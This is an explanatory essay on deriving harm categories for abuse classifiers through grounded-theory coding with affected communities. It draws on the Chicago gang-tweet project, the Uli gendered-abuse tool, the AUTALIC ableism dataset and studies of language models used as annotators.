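Every entry is a hypothesis that the coders have to check against more comments. Corbin and Strauss warn against dropping a hypothesis because of one contrary case, which may reveal a variation. Suppose the woman with chronic pain, whose disability nobody can see, finds a gold star among her own messages. Her profile mentions her condition, so the sender knew. The coders change "visibly disabled" to "known to be disabled" and keep checking.

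The table helps classifier builders separate what a model could detect from what it couldn't. The phenomenon is usually in the comment. The conditions may be in the comment, the post it answers or the recipient's profile, so they indicate what context the model needs. The consequences explain why the category is worth having, but they happen after the comment and usually out of sight, so a definition that depends on them would be hard to apply.

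### Selective coding and the finished categories

In selective coding, the analyst looks for one core category that connects the others and fills in the categories that are still thin. Corbin and Strauss suggest asking what the main analytic idea would be if the findings had to fit in a few sentences. The invented group settles on "other people deciding what I can do". This covers both people who hand out gold stars, who underestimate what a person can do, and people who demand proof, who overestimate it.

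The yoga comment and the one about complaining don't fit this idea well. Corbin and Strauss would have analysts discard any concept that isn't shown to be relevant, even one they are fond of. That advice works better for building a theory than for building a classifier, because a comment can be harmful without fitting the theory. The group therefore keeps both codes as provisional and looks for more examples.

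It now has two finished categories:

- **Patronising praise:** praise or admiration for an everyday activity, addressed to a disabled person who has not presented it as an achievement. The shopping, bus and toast comments belong here. The comments about the degree, the marathon and the first bus trip do not.
- **Disbelief:** a statement or question that treats someone's appearance, or what they did on one occasion, as evidence that they are not disabled or do not need an aid or adjustment. Questions about what help a person wants do not count.

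Annotators would need more detailed rules than these, but the definitions are specific enough to test on a real comment. "Wow you're so brave for living with a DISABILITY", from Phutane and colleagues' study, should count as patronising praise. Read strictly, the definition doesn't cover it, because the sender is praising the person for being disabled, not for an activity. The group has to add "or for simply being disabled", which suggests that the group stopped too early.

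### When to stop

Grounded theorists stop at saturation, when new material no longer adds codes or changes the categories. Researchers often turn this into a number, such as twelve interviews, or 15 to 30 participants. The figure of twelve comes largely from a 2006 study by Greg Guest, Arwen Bunce and Laura Johnson, who tracked when each code first appeared in sixty interviews with women in Ghana and Nigeria. About nine-tenths of the codes appeared in the first twelve interviews.

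This evidence comes from fairly similar people answering similar questions, and it doesn't carry over to posts, because one interview may describe dozens of incidents while a post usually contains one. It also measures when new codes stop appearing, but a code can appear long before the coders understand it. The definition of "gold star", a code that appeared with the first comment, was still changing at the end.

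Some simple arithmetic is more useful for posts. Suppose that one kind of remark makes up a share f of all the relevant posts. The probability that it is missing from n posts drawn at random is

(1 − f)ⁿ

If a kind of remark appears in 2% of posts, a team that codes 50 posts has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of missing it. After 150 posts, the chance falls to about 5%. A team that stops at 50 could therefore easily miss a form of abuse that community members encounter every week.

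Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed another estimate. If each post gets one code, the probability that the next post will need a new code is roughly the number of codes seen exactly once divided by the number of posts. On the first reading of the eight invented comments, three codes appeared only once, so the estimate is 3/8, or about 38%, which is far from saturation. If four codes appeared only once across 200 posts, it would be 2%.

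Both calculations assume random sampling, so they don't strictly apply to posts that the coders went looking for. A team could finish by coding a fresh random batch from its filtered collection and calculating the estimate on that batch alone. Even then, a low estimate wouldn't account for abuse that the filters missed.

### The Chicago gang-violence project

The fullest published example of this kind of coding comes from Columbia University, where social workers and computer scientists studied tweets by young people connected with Chicago gangs. They wanted to help outreach workers find conversations that might lead to a shooting. *Using Natural Language Processing and Qualitative Analysis to Intervene in Gang Violence* (Patton, McKeown and colleagues, 2016) describes the first rounds of coding, which were based on the principles of grounded theory.

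The material came from the network of Gakirah Barnes, a 17-year-old gang member who posted more than 27,000 tweets before she was killed in April 2014. The team collected 10,000 tweets by, to or about her and read about 800 of them closely. This smaller set ran from the day a friend of hers died, allegedly shot by police, to about a week after her own death.

The team hired two young men of colour from a Chicago neighbourhood with a high rate of violence to translate the 800 tweets. For each tweet, they recorded their first reaction, the tone and an explanation of the language. A social work professor and two master's students then used the translations to write a codebook. In a random sample of 50 tweets, they found 26 themes, including aggression, grief, threats, money and relationships. They used these themes to code all 800 tweets.

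By the arithmetic above, a theme found in 2% of the tweets had about a one-in-three chance of being absent from that sample of 50. But the team did return to the tweets coded as aggression or threat and asked of each, "why was this communicated?" They looked for a precipitating event such as a death, read the author's profile, and examined the content, clues to offline circumstances, the tone, and the point at which a conversation turned hostile. This was close to axial coding, though the team called it the Digital Urban Violence Analysis Approach. It led to a finding about process, that aggressive posts often followed posts about the loss of a friend or relative.

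The team then recoded the tweets. In meetings with the social workers and the data scientists, the young men explained expressions that had come up. Afterward, the researchers reduced the 26 codes to three: aggression, grief and other. They called this step selective coding but did not use it to find a core category. They grouped the codes by a pattern they saw in the data and by how frequent the codes were, which suited the classifier they planned to train.

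Two social work students coded the test set with the three labels and reached a kappa of 0.62. Patton and colleagues call this moderate, and suspect that gang vocabulary lowered it. Annotators in later work by Chang and colleagues agreed much more often, but neither result shows whether the young men would have defined the same categories.

### How the hired men changed the readings

*Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion* (Frey, Patton and colleagues, 2018) describes the work of the project's community experts in more detail. A violence prevention organisation in Chicago recommended two young men for the role, one Black and one Latino, who had both left gangs. Columbia's School of Social Work hired them and gave them tablets and training. They began by interpreting 185 tweets.

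At first, the insiders, who knew gang life, left out much of what the researchers needed. They didn't think of their knowledge as expertise, and they couldn't tell which parts of it were common knowledge. The researchers therefore had them annotate tweets with partners who knew nothing about gang life, whose confusion showed them what to explain. Any group of insiders might have this difficulty, because people seldom explain what seems obvious to them.

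Their explanations changed the meaning of some posts completely:

| In the post | What an outsider might think | What the experts explained |
|---|---|---|
| A clapping-hands emoji | Applause | Shooting someone |
| A denial of having killed somebody's friend | A reference to a real killing | A lyric by the Chicago rapper Lil Durk |
| "Smokin" with a person's name | Smoking cannabis | An insult to a dead rival, and a boast about killing him |
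| "Lacking" | Being short of something | Being caught off guard, or without a gun |

The corrections could make a post seem less violent or more violent. The lyric looks like aggression but isn't, while the remark about smoking looks like drug use but is a boast about a killing. Police departments also search social media, so a misread lyric could make someone a suspect. The team shared its methods with violence prevention groups but declined to share them with the police.

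Frey and colleagues give examples but don't report how many labels changed, so the overall effect of the experts' readings is unknown. One measured result is the accuracy of the project's program for identifying parts of speech. The program, which drew on the experts' interpretations, was right 89.8% of the time, compared with 81.5% for a standard tool made for Twitter.

Social work students did most of the later coding. They studied the experts' interpretations, practised on 100 posts and 20 accounts, and then labelled 100 tweets a week each. Two students coded each tweet, and one of the experts or a specialist in the lab settled their disagreements. The experts sometimes disagreed with each other because they had lived different lives. Frey and colleagues accept that two people cannot represent a whole community. They add that the annotation method kept changing, which made it hard to retrain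 the two experts, and that the project may have lost some of their insight as a result.

The experts gave fewer general explanations once they were adding little new information, which Frey and colleagues describe as approaching saturation. The experts were still needed because conflicts between gangs kept changing. Saturation applies to the material at a given time, and a new feud can introduce a name or an emoji that nobody has coded.

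### What the three categories lost

An outreach worker who sees the label "aggression" can't tell whether the post is a threat, a boast or another of the five kinds the team merged into it. A threat may call for a visit that evening, while hypervigilance, a constant watchfulness for danger, suggests the writer is frightened. One tweet in Frey and colleagues' paper warns that anybody could be shot and that nobody should be caught without a gun. They define aggression to include any mention of physical violence, so the tweet would presumably count, although it reads as advice about staying alive.

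Allowing only one of the three labels per post also hides posts that belong to more than one. In another of their examples, the writer boasts about a dead rival and, in the same tweet, mourns a friend killed by police. *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention*, a separate study from the same project, let annotators tick any combination of aggression, loss and substance use for 1,851 tweets with images. This restored some of the distinctions lost in the three-way choice, including drugs, which had been part of "other".

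Aggression also appears to be the category annotators agreed on least. At least one annotator saw aggression in 457 tweets, but a majority did in only 185 of them, or 40%. For loss, a majority agreed on 308 of 397 tweets, or 78%. The annotators included both students and community experts, and a category that combines boasts, fear and threats leaves a lot of room for disagreement.

Merging the codes made sense because only 329 of the 4,936 tweets that Chang and colleagues labelled were aggressive. Five separate categories would have averaged about 66 examples each, which was very little for training a classifier in 2018. Even with the merged category, their best model had a precision of 38% and a recall of 46% on aggression, compared with 79% and 73% on loss. An earlier type of model also mistook angry grief for aggression.

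A classifier that reads each tweet alone can't use the finding that aggression often follows loss, so Chang and colleagues gave their model information about the author's recent tweets and contacts, including how strongly the words of the previous two days suggested loss or aggression. This context raised precision on aggression from 36% to 38% and recall from 41% to 46%. The gain is small, but it shows that relationships found in axial coding can be useful even if they don't become categories.

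Teams now have less reason to merge codes so early, because a policy-conditioned classifier doesn't need hundreds of labelled examples for each code. Even a team that trains a conventional classifier can store the detailed codes with the data and merge them only for training, so that others can group them differently later.

### Does axial coding force the data?

Glaser's charge of forcing applies to the coding paradigm because an analyst who starts with headings for conditions, actions and consequences will find something to put under each. Holton's *The Coding Process and Its Challenges* describes the classic procedure that Glaser defended, which has no axial stage. The researcher does open coding, then selective coding, and then uses theoretical coding to relate the results to each other.

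Kelle thinks Glaser exaggerates but is partly right. The coding paradigm comes from a tradition in American social theory that focuses on what individuals intend and do, so someone studying large institutions might need different headings. But the paradigm is close to how people ordinarily explain behaviour, and Glaser himself had recommended similar ideas in his 1978 list of theoretical codes, which includes causes, contexts, conditions and consequences. Kelle also finds that list harder for beginners to use than the paradigm, because it gives them many terms and little guidance on combining them.

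The most helpful part of Kelle's argument is based on the philosopher Karl Popper's idea of falsifiability. A precise claim like "abuse contains hostile words" has a lot of empirical content, since many observations would contradict it. If coders start with that claim, they will pass over the shopping comment. "Things happen under certain conditions" has almost no content and rules out nothing, so coders can use it as a prompt without deciding the answer in advance. By this test, an existing list of harm categories is a much greater danger to open coding than the paradigm.

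Charmaz (2006), in *Constructing Grounded Theory*, describes the method's guidelines as "heuristic devices rather than formulaic rules". She regards axial coding as highly structured and treats it as optional, which seems right for harm categories. The headings helped the invented coders notice that gold stars depend on the sender knowing about the disability. But the paradigm's emphasis on intentions could mislead them, because many people who send patronising compliments mean well. If the coders can only guess what belongs under a heading, they can leave it blank.

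### Substantive and formal theory

Glaser and Strauss distinguished two kinds of grounded theory. A substantive theory concerns one area of social life, such as patient care or race relations, while a formal theory concerns a general concept found in many areas, such as stigma or authority. Their account of dying in hospitals was substantive. They later wrote a formal theory of "status passage", the movement from one social position to another, which treated dying as one case among many.

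The invented category of patronising praise is substantive, since it comes from comments to disabled people. A formal version might be praise that reveals low expectations. It might cover people congratulating an older woman on sending an email, or colleagues calling a Black lawyer articulate. But the coders have read no comments of either kind. The exception for people who present something as an achievement might not hold in those settings, and the category might need other exceptions. To make the formal claim, the coders would have to sample those settings and compare them, much as researchers do to construct a derived etic.

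Corbin and Strauss say that more abstract concepts apply more widely, and that anyone who uses a theory in a new situation has to discover how far it fits. Abstraction also makes a category harder to use in a classifier. "Other people deciding what I can do" applies to many groups, but two annotators would struggle to agree on which comments it covers.

The Chicago work shows how local a substantive result can be. Chang and colleagues trained their model with word embeddings, which are numerical representations of words learned from how people use them. They compared embeddings from several collections of text by F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the three categories. Embeddings from the young people's own social network scored 67.2, compared with 62.5 for those from tweets posted in the part of the South Side where the gangs were based and 61.2 for those from a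 general collection of African American English. If the meanings of words differ that much within one city, a study of one network can support claims about that network but only suggest hypotheses about others.

### Can a language model do the coding?

Felkner, Thompson and May (2024) tested in *GPT is Not an Annotator* whether a language model could take over some of this distressing work from community members. They extended the WinoQueer method to antisemitism by surveying 203 Jewish adults, most of them white Americans, about stereotypes they had encountered. Human experts extracted the stereotypes from the written answers, and the resulting benchmark is called WinoSemitism. The researchers then had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo extract stereotypes from the answers to both this survey and the WinoQueer survey.

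The task was easier than open coding because the model only had to extract statements from one answer at a time, without comparing answers or developing categories. The researchers also asked it for exactly as many statements as the humans had found, which nobody would know in a real project. The model still did badly. On the WinoQueer answers, 38% of its statements were correct and 22% needed only grammatical repairs. Another 31% were stereotypes that were not in the answer, and 6% stated the opposite of what the respondent had described. On the Jewish survey, it invented nearly 20% of its statements and reversed the respondent's meaning in about 3%.

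The reversals were most common for lesbians, at 29%. Several lesbian respondents had described men catcalling them, but the model produced "Lesbians catcall others", turning the victims into the perpetrators. The inventions were mostly stock phrases, such as "are greedy" for Jewish people and "are confused" for LGBTQ+ people. For most answers that mentioned queer sexuality, the model wrote some version of "are promiscuous". A human coder who did this would be merging codes without comparing them.

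Felkner and colleagues point out that these stock phrases are real stereotypes and belong in a benchmark. But the respondents hadn't mentioned them in those answers. The model was supplying what people in general say about a group, when the purpose of the survey was to learn what its members had experienced. In Berry's terms, this is an imposed etic. These errors also cast doubt on some of the correct statements, since a model that often guesses "are greedy" will sometimes be right by luck.

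These errors affected the finished benchmarks. The researchers built one version of each from the human statements and one from the model's, then used both to score the same 20 language models for bias. If the versions measured the same thing, their scores would rise and fall together. The human version's scores explained only 14% of the variation in the model version's scores for WinoQueer (R² = 0.14), compared with 73% for WinoSemitism.

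GPT-3.5 was an old model by 2024, and its error rates poorly predict those of models from 2025 and 2026. Felkner and colleagues acknowledged that other models or prompts might do better. Current models are much less likely to confuse a victim with a perpetrator in a plain sentence. Their tendency to replace an unusual account with a familiar one could be harder to remove and to notice, because a fluent model will make the familiar version sound like a reasonable summary.

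A team that wants to use a current model should therefore repeat the comparison on its own material. It could take 100 unpublished accounts and have two community members and the model code each one, without telling the model how many codes to find. Other community members would then judge all the codes without knowing who or what had produced them. They should count the codes the model missed as well as those it invented or reversed, separately for each subgroup, since an average would have hidden what happened to the lesbian respondents.

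Even a model that did well would be safer for some tasks than for others. It could search a large collection for comments that resemble the toast example, or find similar comments that the coders had coded differently. Both uses would reduce the amount of abuse people have to read, and members could check the results quickly. Having the model propose the first codes is riskier, because if it had suggested "encouragement" for the shopping comment, the wheelchair user might have accepted it and never thought of "gold star".

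## Turning categories into labels for a classifier

Under the invented group's definition of patronising praise, a comment counts only if the recipient hasn't presented the activity as an achievement. A classifier given only the comment "You took the bus by yourself? Good for you!" can't check this, because the necessary information is in the post above it. Other categories depend on who is speaking or what has already happened between two people. The coders usually have this information when they form a category, but annotators and models often don't.

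Categories may also overlap. "You climbed the stairs all by yourself! You hardly need that chair" is both patronising praise and disbelief. A theory can allow for this overlap, but a classifier limited to one label per comment will learn from whichever label the annotator happened to pick.

Some categories are too rare for a classifier to learn. Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024), in *Let Guidelines Guide You*, trained a model on a collection of about 20,000 social media comments, in which annotators had sorted the sexist ones into 11 categories. Two of the categories had only 18 and 14 comments in the test set, and the model identified none of them. The model also confused larger categories, assigning 140 of the 192 comments in one category to another.

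### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

Before writing instructions, a team has to decide whether annotators should apply the scheme or give their own opinions. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls the first approach prescriptive and the second descriptive. In prescriptive annotation, everyone applies the one belief stated in the guidelines, so a disagreement means that someone made a mistake or that the guidelines have a gap. Descriptive annotation is more like a survey, and a disagreement may just show that people see the post differently.

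To show the contrast, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had them all label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not:

| What the group received | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
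| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

People given a short definition agreed with each other no more than those who gave their personal opinion. Grounded theory coding tends to produce definitions of about that length, so annotators given "praise for an everyday activity" will probably apply it inconsistently.

Bhandari recommends the prescriptive approach for content moderation. It also suits a finished community-derived scheme, because the community has already debated and decided what should count as harm, and the annotators' job is to apply that decision. With descriptive annotation, the two or three people labeling each post would decide again based on their own opinions. Röttger and colleagues estimate that representing a population's views on each post would take dozens or even hundreds of annotators.

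The descriptive approach is more useful earlier, when the team still needs to learn where community members disagree. The team can ask 30 members for their own views on 50 difficult posts, use their answers to write the rules, and then switch to prescriptive annotation for the training data. Röttger and colleagues warn that choosing one belief to encode can exclude minority views if marginalised people have no part in the choice. But written guidelines at least let outsiders see what the team decided and object to it.

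### Writing and testing the codebook

A codebook entry has to answer the questions annotators will ask when nobody from the original group is in the room. For patronising praise, it might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Patronising praise |
|---|---|
| Definition | Praise or admiration for an everyday activity, or for simply being disabled, addressed to a disabled person who has not presented it as an achievement |
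| Include | Kindly meant praise, and praise from friends and relatives |
| Exclude | Praise for things people congratulate anyone on, such as a degree or a marathon |
| Borderline, counts | "You cook for yourself? I'm impressed!" to a blind man who posted a recipe |
| Borderline, does not count | The same comment to a blind man who posted that he had just cooked his first meal since losing his sight |
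| Missing information | If the label depends on a post that is not shown, choose "cannot tell" |
| Overlap | If the comment also expresses disbelief, mark both |

Borderline examples work best in pairs that differ in one detail, because annotators can see that this detail changes the label. Each category's entry in the annotation guide also needs a rule for labeling examples when information is missing. Otherwise, some annotators will guess and others will choose "harmless", and nobody will be able to tell from the labels which they did.

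The next step is a pilot in which two or more people who did not write the codebook separately label perhaps 100 posts, including many harmless posts that resemble harmful ones. The team calculates agreement for each category, then reviews each disagreement. If an annotator misread a rule, more training may be enough. If no rule covers the post, the team should add one. If the annotators imagined different situations, the team should show them more context. Sometimes two people understand both the rule and the post and still disagree, and then the group that owns the scheme has to decide.

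After each revision, the team has to relabel the posts it labelled under the old rules, or the training data will contain two versions of the category. Before the revisions begin, the team should also set aside some posts for testing, because a codebook adjusted to fit 100 particular posts will work better on those posts than on new ones.

Rare categories leave few examples for training and testing a classifier. Suppose patronising praise makes up 1% of 8,000 labelled posts, or 80 examples. If the team keeps a fifth of the data for testing, it has 64 examples to train the model and 16 to test it. Each test example the model misses lowers its measured recall by about six percentage points. The team can look for more examples, merge the category with a related one, as the Chicago project did, or use a policy-conditioned classifier. It will want a larger test set whichever option it chooses.

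### Uli's three questions

The Uli project, which built the Indian browser tool, took most of these steps. Between July and October 2021, Arora and colleagues held interviews and focus groups over Zoom with more than thirty activists and researchers who worked on gender and minority rights in South Asia. The participants wanted the tool to catch abuse that platforms leave up because it breaks none of their rules. They also stressed that whether a post was abusive depended on who wrote it, whom it addressed and what was happening at the time.

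The Uli team's long first list of labels included themes such as transphobia and body shaming, kinds of abuse such as threats and sarcasm, and whether the abuse was explicit. The team kept only two labels, one for whether a post was gendered abuse and one for whether it was explicit or aggressive. They shortened the list partly because the annotators would be activists with other work to do. That was considerate, but the final labels don't distinguish threats from body shaming.

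Once agreement within the team passed 0.3, it brought in the outside annotators. They worked in pairs, labelling 100 posts and discussing their differences, and repeated this two or three times. Some had misunderstood the guidelines. Others had pictured different recipients for the same post, which is what led the team to split the question about gendered abuse. The final version asked three things:

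1. Is the post gendered abuse when it is not directed at a person of marginalised gender or sexuality?
2. Is it gendered abuse when it is directed at such a person?
3. Is it explicit or aggressive?

"Women have no business in parliament" is misogynistic whoever receives it, so the answer to the first question is yes. "Nobody wants to hear from you" doesn't mention gender. It is rude when sent to a man, but the activists regarded any hateful post aimed at a woman or a queer person as gendered abuse, whatever its wording. The second question lets an annotator record this without guessing who received the post.

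This works well for a tool like Uli, because the recipient is the person who installed it. A platform that used the second label would have to know or guess each recipient's gender.

Between March and July 2022, the annotators labelled 7,638 posts in Indian English, 7,714 in Hindi and 7,914 in Tamil. Most posts had a single reader (6,035 of the English ones, for example). Arora and colleagues trained models on those posts and tested them on posts with several readers, taking the majority answer as correct. The better model was XLM-T, a multilingual model trained on tweets. They measured it by macro F1. The formula for F1, with P for precision and R for recall, is:

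F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no", so the rarer answer counts as much as the common one. In each cell below, the first number is Krippendorff's alpha for the annotators and the second is XLM-T's macro F1:

| Question | English | Hindi | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse when not directed at a person of marginalised gender | 0.40 / 0.77 | 0.40 / 0.74 | 0.49 / 0.82 |
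| Abuse when directed at such a person | 0.26 / 0.70 | 0.31 / 0.73 | 0.41 / 0.85 |
| Explicit or aggressive | 0.35 / 0.74 | 0.50 / 0.81 | 0.72 / 0.90 |

Agreement was lowest on the second question in all three languages, so stating the recipient's gender did not make annotators agree on what counted as abuse. One English annotator found a single post that was abusive only when directed at a person of marginalised gender, while another found 547. They read different posts, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

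The questions may also have confused annotators. In about 1,000 readings, an annotator marked a post as abuse when not directed at a person of marginalised gender, but not as abuse when directed at one, which makes little sense. The final list in Arora and colleagues' paper appears to swap the two questions' definitions, and the organisers of a later competition numbered the questions in the opposite order, so anyone reusing the data should check which column is which.

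*Overview of the 2023 ICON Shared Task on Gendered Abuse Detection* (Vaidya, Joshi and colleagues, 2024) reports that nine teams registered for that competition and two submitted systems. On the question about posts directed at a person of marginalised gender, the two systems had F1 scores of 0.616 and 0.228. Both used an older kind of neural network, and neither did as well as XLM-T had, although the scores may not be strictly comparable. When the better team added other hate speech datasets to its training data, its score fell to 0.572. One team's result proves little, but the drop isn't surprising because those datasets defined abuse differently.

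### AUTALIC and the sentences that needed more context

*AUTALIC* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset of 2,400 Reddit sentences about autism, built to help detect ableism aimed at autistic people. Nine student volunteers, at least three of them neurodivergent, labelled the sentences. Three people read each sentence and could also see the ones immediately before and after it. Their training covered the history of prejudice against autistic people and included contrasts such as "I am not autistic" and "At least I am not autistic", where "at least" implies relief. They also had a glossary of 34 terms.

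*Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (Rizvi, 2025) describes how the labels came from earlier trials with six other annotators, four of them neurodivergent. The first scheme separated explicit from implicit ableism, and agreement was worse than chance, at about −0.3. The team then added a label for unrelated sentences and, in the next round, separated ableism in general from hostility to autistic people in particular. It later dropped most of these distinctions. Asking annotators which of two sentences was more ableist took twice as long as labelling on a scale and produced the lowest agreement. In a final design session, the annotators settled on two labels, anti-autistic and not anti-autistic.

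In AUTALIC itself, annotators still had three labels: "ableist" (used 1,023 times), "not ableist" (5,582) and "needs more context" (595), which also covered sentences that had nothing to do with autism. Rizvi and colleagues then merged "needs more context" with "not ableist". The annotators in the earlier trials had reasoned that a sentence unrelated to autism can't be anti-autistic. That holds for a complaint about missing a webinar, one of their examples, but not for a sentence that might be ableist depending on who wrote it. Over half of the hard sentences in those trials had needed more context.

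Suppose one annotator calls a sentence ableist and the other two can't tell. After "cannot tell" is merged into "not ableist", the sentence is labeled "not ableist" by two votes to one, and a model trained on it learns to treat such sentences as harmless. It would have been better to give annotators separate options for "unrelated" and "cannot tell" from the start, and merge only "unrelated" into "not ableist".

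There is a reasonable argument for labeling some disputed sentences "not ableist", as Rizvi and colleagues did. One such sentence used a term for how well an autistic person functions, which many autistic people consider ableist. But its author may have been an autistic person asking for advice, and flagging the post could have silenced them. A moderation system might well treat uncertain posts as not ableist too, but the team could make that decision after training and keep the uncertainty in the data.

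Even after the merger, average agreement was only 0.25 by Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators. Annotators who labelled soon after the training agreed more with the others, so a refresher halfway through might have helped.

By majority vote, 242 of the 2,400 sentences were ableist. Each of these received two or three "ableist" votes, so together they account for at most 726 of the 1,023 "ableist" votes. That leaves at least 297 sentences that only one of the three annotators called ableist, more than the 242 that a majority did.

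The small share of ableist sentences also makes accuracy, the proportion of all labels a model gets right, a misleading measure. A classifier that never flags anything would be right about every sentence that isn't ableist:

accuracy = (2,400 − 242) / 2,400 = 2,158 / 2,400 ≈ 0.90

It would also miss all 242 ableist sentences, so its recall and F1 for the ableist class would be zero. A classifier that flagged every sentence would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.10, for an F1 of about 0.18.

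Several of the tested models did little better than that:

| Model | F1 |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on word counts | 0.20 |
| BERT, an older language model, before training on AUTALIC | 0.43 |
| BERT after training on AUTALIC | 0.90 |
| Llama 3, by prompt | 0.09 to 0.15 |
| Gemma 2, by prompt | 0.19 to 0.34 |
| Mistral, by prompt | 0.24 to 0.34 |
| DeepSeek, by prompt | 0.55 to 0.59 |

The trained BERT's F1 score of 0.90 looks too high given how little people agreed on the labels, and Rizvi and colleagues warn that the model still had a high rate of false positives. They don't specify how they averaged F1. If they weighted the two classes by size, a classifier that never flags anything would already score 0.85. The test set was also small. It was a fifth of the data, or 480 sentences, of which only about 48 would be ableist.

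The prompted models had fewer than ten billion parameters. Their mistakes tended to hurt the people the dataset is meant to protect. Among the sentences where the models disagreed with unanimous annotators, Llama flagged 42 that no annotator had, and 29 of these came from autistic people's discussions with one another. The models flagged one post that described an organisation's view that autistic people are broken, even though the writer went on to reject that view. Using AUTALIC for automated moderation requires approval from Rizvi and colleagues.

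### Later tests with language models

*Beyond Keywords* (Rizvi, Strickland et al., 2025), one of two follow-up studies that used the same material, compared explanations from four small models with those from autistic graduate students. The students considered who was speaking and what effect the words might have, while the models mostly reacted to particular words. The models flagged "aspie" when autistic people used it about themselves, and did not flag descriptions of autism as a deficit even after being given 58 examples that people had labelled anti-autistic. However, the models had to explain each decision in under five words, which left little room for context.

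The models also used "needs more context" and "not ableist" almost interchangeably, and the study concludes that two labels are enough. This seems like a weak reason to drop the third. If a model can't distinguish a harmless sentence from one it lacks the information to judge, the model is at fault, and a test needs both labels to detect that.

The second study, *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues, 2026), tested ten models of up to 20 billion parameters, including two built as safety classifiers. Part of the study compared the models' reasoning on 15 sentences with that of two autistic annotators. One sentence asked whether "autism speak" used to be good. The annotators recognised the charity Autism Speaks and saw a sincere question, while most of the models treated it as a question about how autistic people talk and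 flagged it. The annotators also noticed a possible slur in a community meme that no model flagged. When a sentence was truly ambiguous, the annotators left it undecided, but most of the models labelled it anti-autistic.

The study acknowledges that fifteen sentences can only suggest what to look for. Its conclusion that no prompt could supply the missing knowledge is too strong, at least for Autism Speaks. The glossary given to AUTALIC's human annotators included the charity, and a team could put the same glossary in a model's instructions.

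*Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026) is more encouraging. Disabled participants judged annotations by GPT-4o and by trained members of the disability community. The participants agreed equally with both. They preferred the AI's annotations for their consistency and accessible style, though they valued the emotional depth of the human ones. A clear explanation can persuade people to accept a doubtful label, so their agreement doesn't show how much ableism the model would miss.

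*ABLEIST* (2025) reports results for narrower categories, including infantilisation, which is close to patronising praise. A model's macro F1 on infantilisation was 0.65 in one setup without examples and 0.76 in another with a few examples. Examples gave mixed results on AUTALIC, so a team should test whether they help on its own categories.

None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, which probably make fewer of the keyword mistakes. But even a better model can't use a post that isn't included in its input.

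### Recording what each step loses

Each step from an interview to a label discards information, most of which takes little effort to save at the time but cannot be recovered later.

| Step | What is lost | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| From an account or post to a code | The situation, and why it hurt | The original text where the person consents, and the memo |
| From codes to a definition | Cases that did not fit, and distinctions the group merged | The detailed codes, the rejected cases and the reasons |
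| From a definition to one person's label | The rule the annotator used, and any doubt | The rule's number, "cannot tell", and the context shown |
| From several labels to one | The outvoted answers | Every annotator's label |
| From labels to a score | Differences between categories, and changes to the rules | Results and counts for each category, and the codebook version |

Arora and colleagues' dataset and AUTALIC were both released with every annotator's labels, so later users can combine the labels differently. Recording the rule behind each label is less common. Ruggeri and colleagues tried it with 12 written rules on a simpler task, deciding whether sentences from news articles were subjective or objective. One pair of annotators chose a label for each of 200 sentences. The other pair never saw the labels and chose only the rules that applied, which the researchers then converted into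 labels.

The pair who chose rules picked different ones for 115 sentences, but in 66 of those cases the rules led to the same label. Ordinary annotation would have counted those 66 as agreement. In a harm scheme, two people might both mark a comment as patronising praise, one because shopping is an everyday task and the other because the tone is gushing. The second reason isn't in the codebook, and it would lead the annotator to mislabel the marathon example. The pair who chose labels admitted that they relied more on their own judgement over time and consulted the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences.

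Recording rules takes about 150 minutes for 100 sentences, compared with 60 for labels alone. A faster version would ask for the rule only when an annotator flags a post or chooses "cannot tell". Ruggeri and colleagues object to collecting both a label and a rule, because people may decide on the label first and then look for a rule to justify it. Some surely will, but the team would still learn which rules people rely on, and after changing a rule, it could start by rereading the posts for which annotators cited it.

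Knowing which labels came from members of the community is also useful. The 2026 follow-up was able to give more weight to annotators who were autistic or accepting of autistic people because all the annotators had completed questionnaires on their autistic traits and their attitudes toward autistic people. This information is sensitive, and in a group of three, an annotator may be identifiable even from an anonymous number. Before annotation starts, a team should ask annotators whether it may keep this information and who may see it.

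## Community-derived and expert-written categories compared

A team can skip the interviews and coding and start from a list that experts have already written. A well-documented example belongs to AILuminate, a benchmark that grades chatbots on how well they resist requests for harmful content. It comes from MLCommons, a nonprofit association that develops standard tests for AI systems. Version 1.0 has twelve harm categories, which its authors call hazards:

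| Group | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons (such as nerve gas or nuclear bombs) |
| Nonphysical | Nonviolent crimes, hate, defamation, privacy, intellectual property |
| Contextual | Sexual content, specialized advice (election, financial, health, legal) |

Contextual hazards are harmful in some products and harmless in others, so a company can leave them out of its test.

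### How experts wrote AILuminate's categories

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) reports that a working group made design decisions by consensus. Anyone could join, but most members were researchers and engineers. Its authors come from companies such as NVIDIA, Meta, Google and Intel, many universities, and a few civil society organisations, including Tattle Civic Tech, which makes the Uli browser tool.

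The group wanted an international standard for a set of hazards, wide adoption of that standard, and more cooperation among companies, academics, governments and nonprofits. Ghosh and colleagues add that a taxonomy has to be simple for people to adopt it. Peter Mattson, the president of MLCommons, described the purpose to AIwire as "product safety", meaning near-term, practical hazards to or from a product's users (*Shining a Light on AI Risks*, 2024). A short list that companies in many countries can accept serves these aims better than a detailed account of what one group of people finds hurtful.

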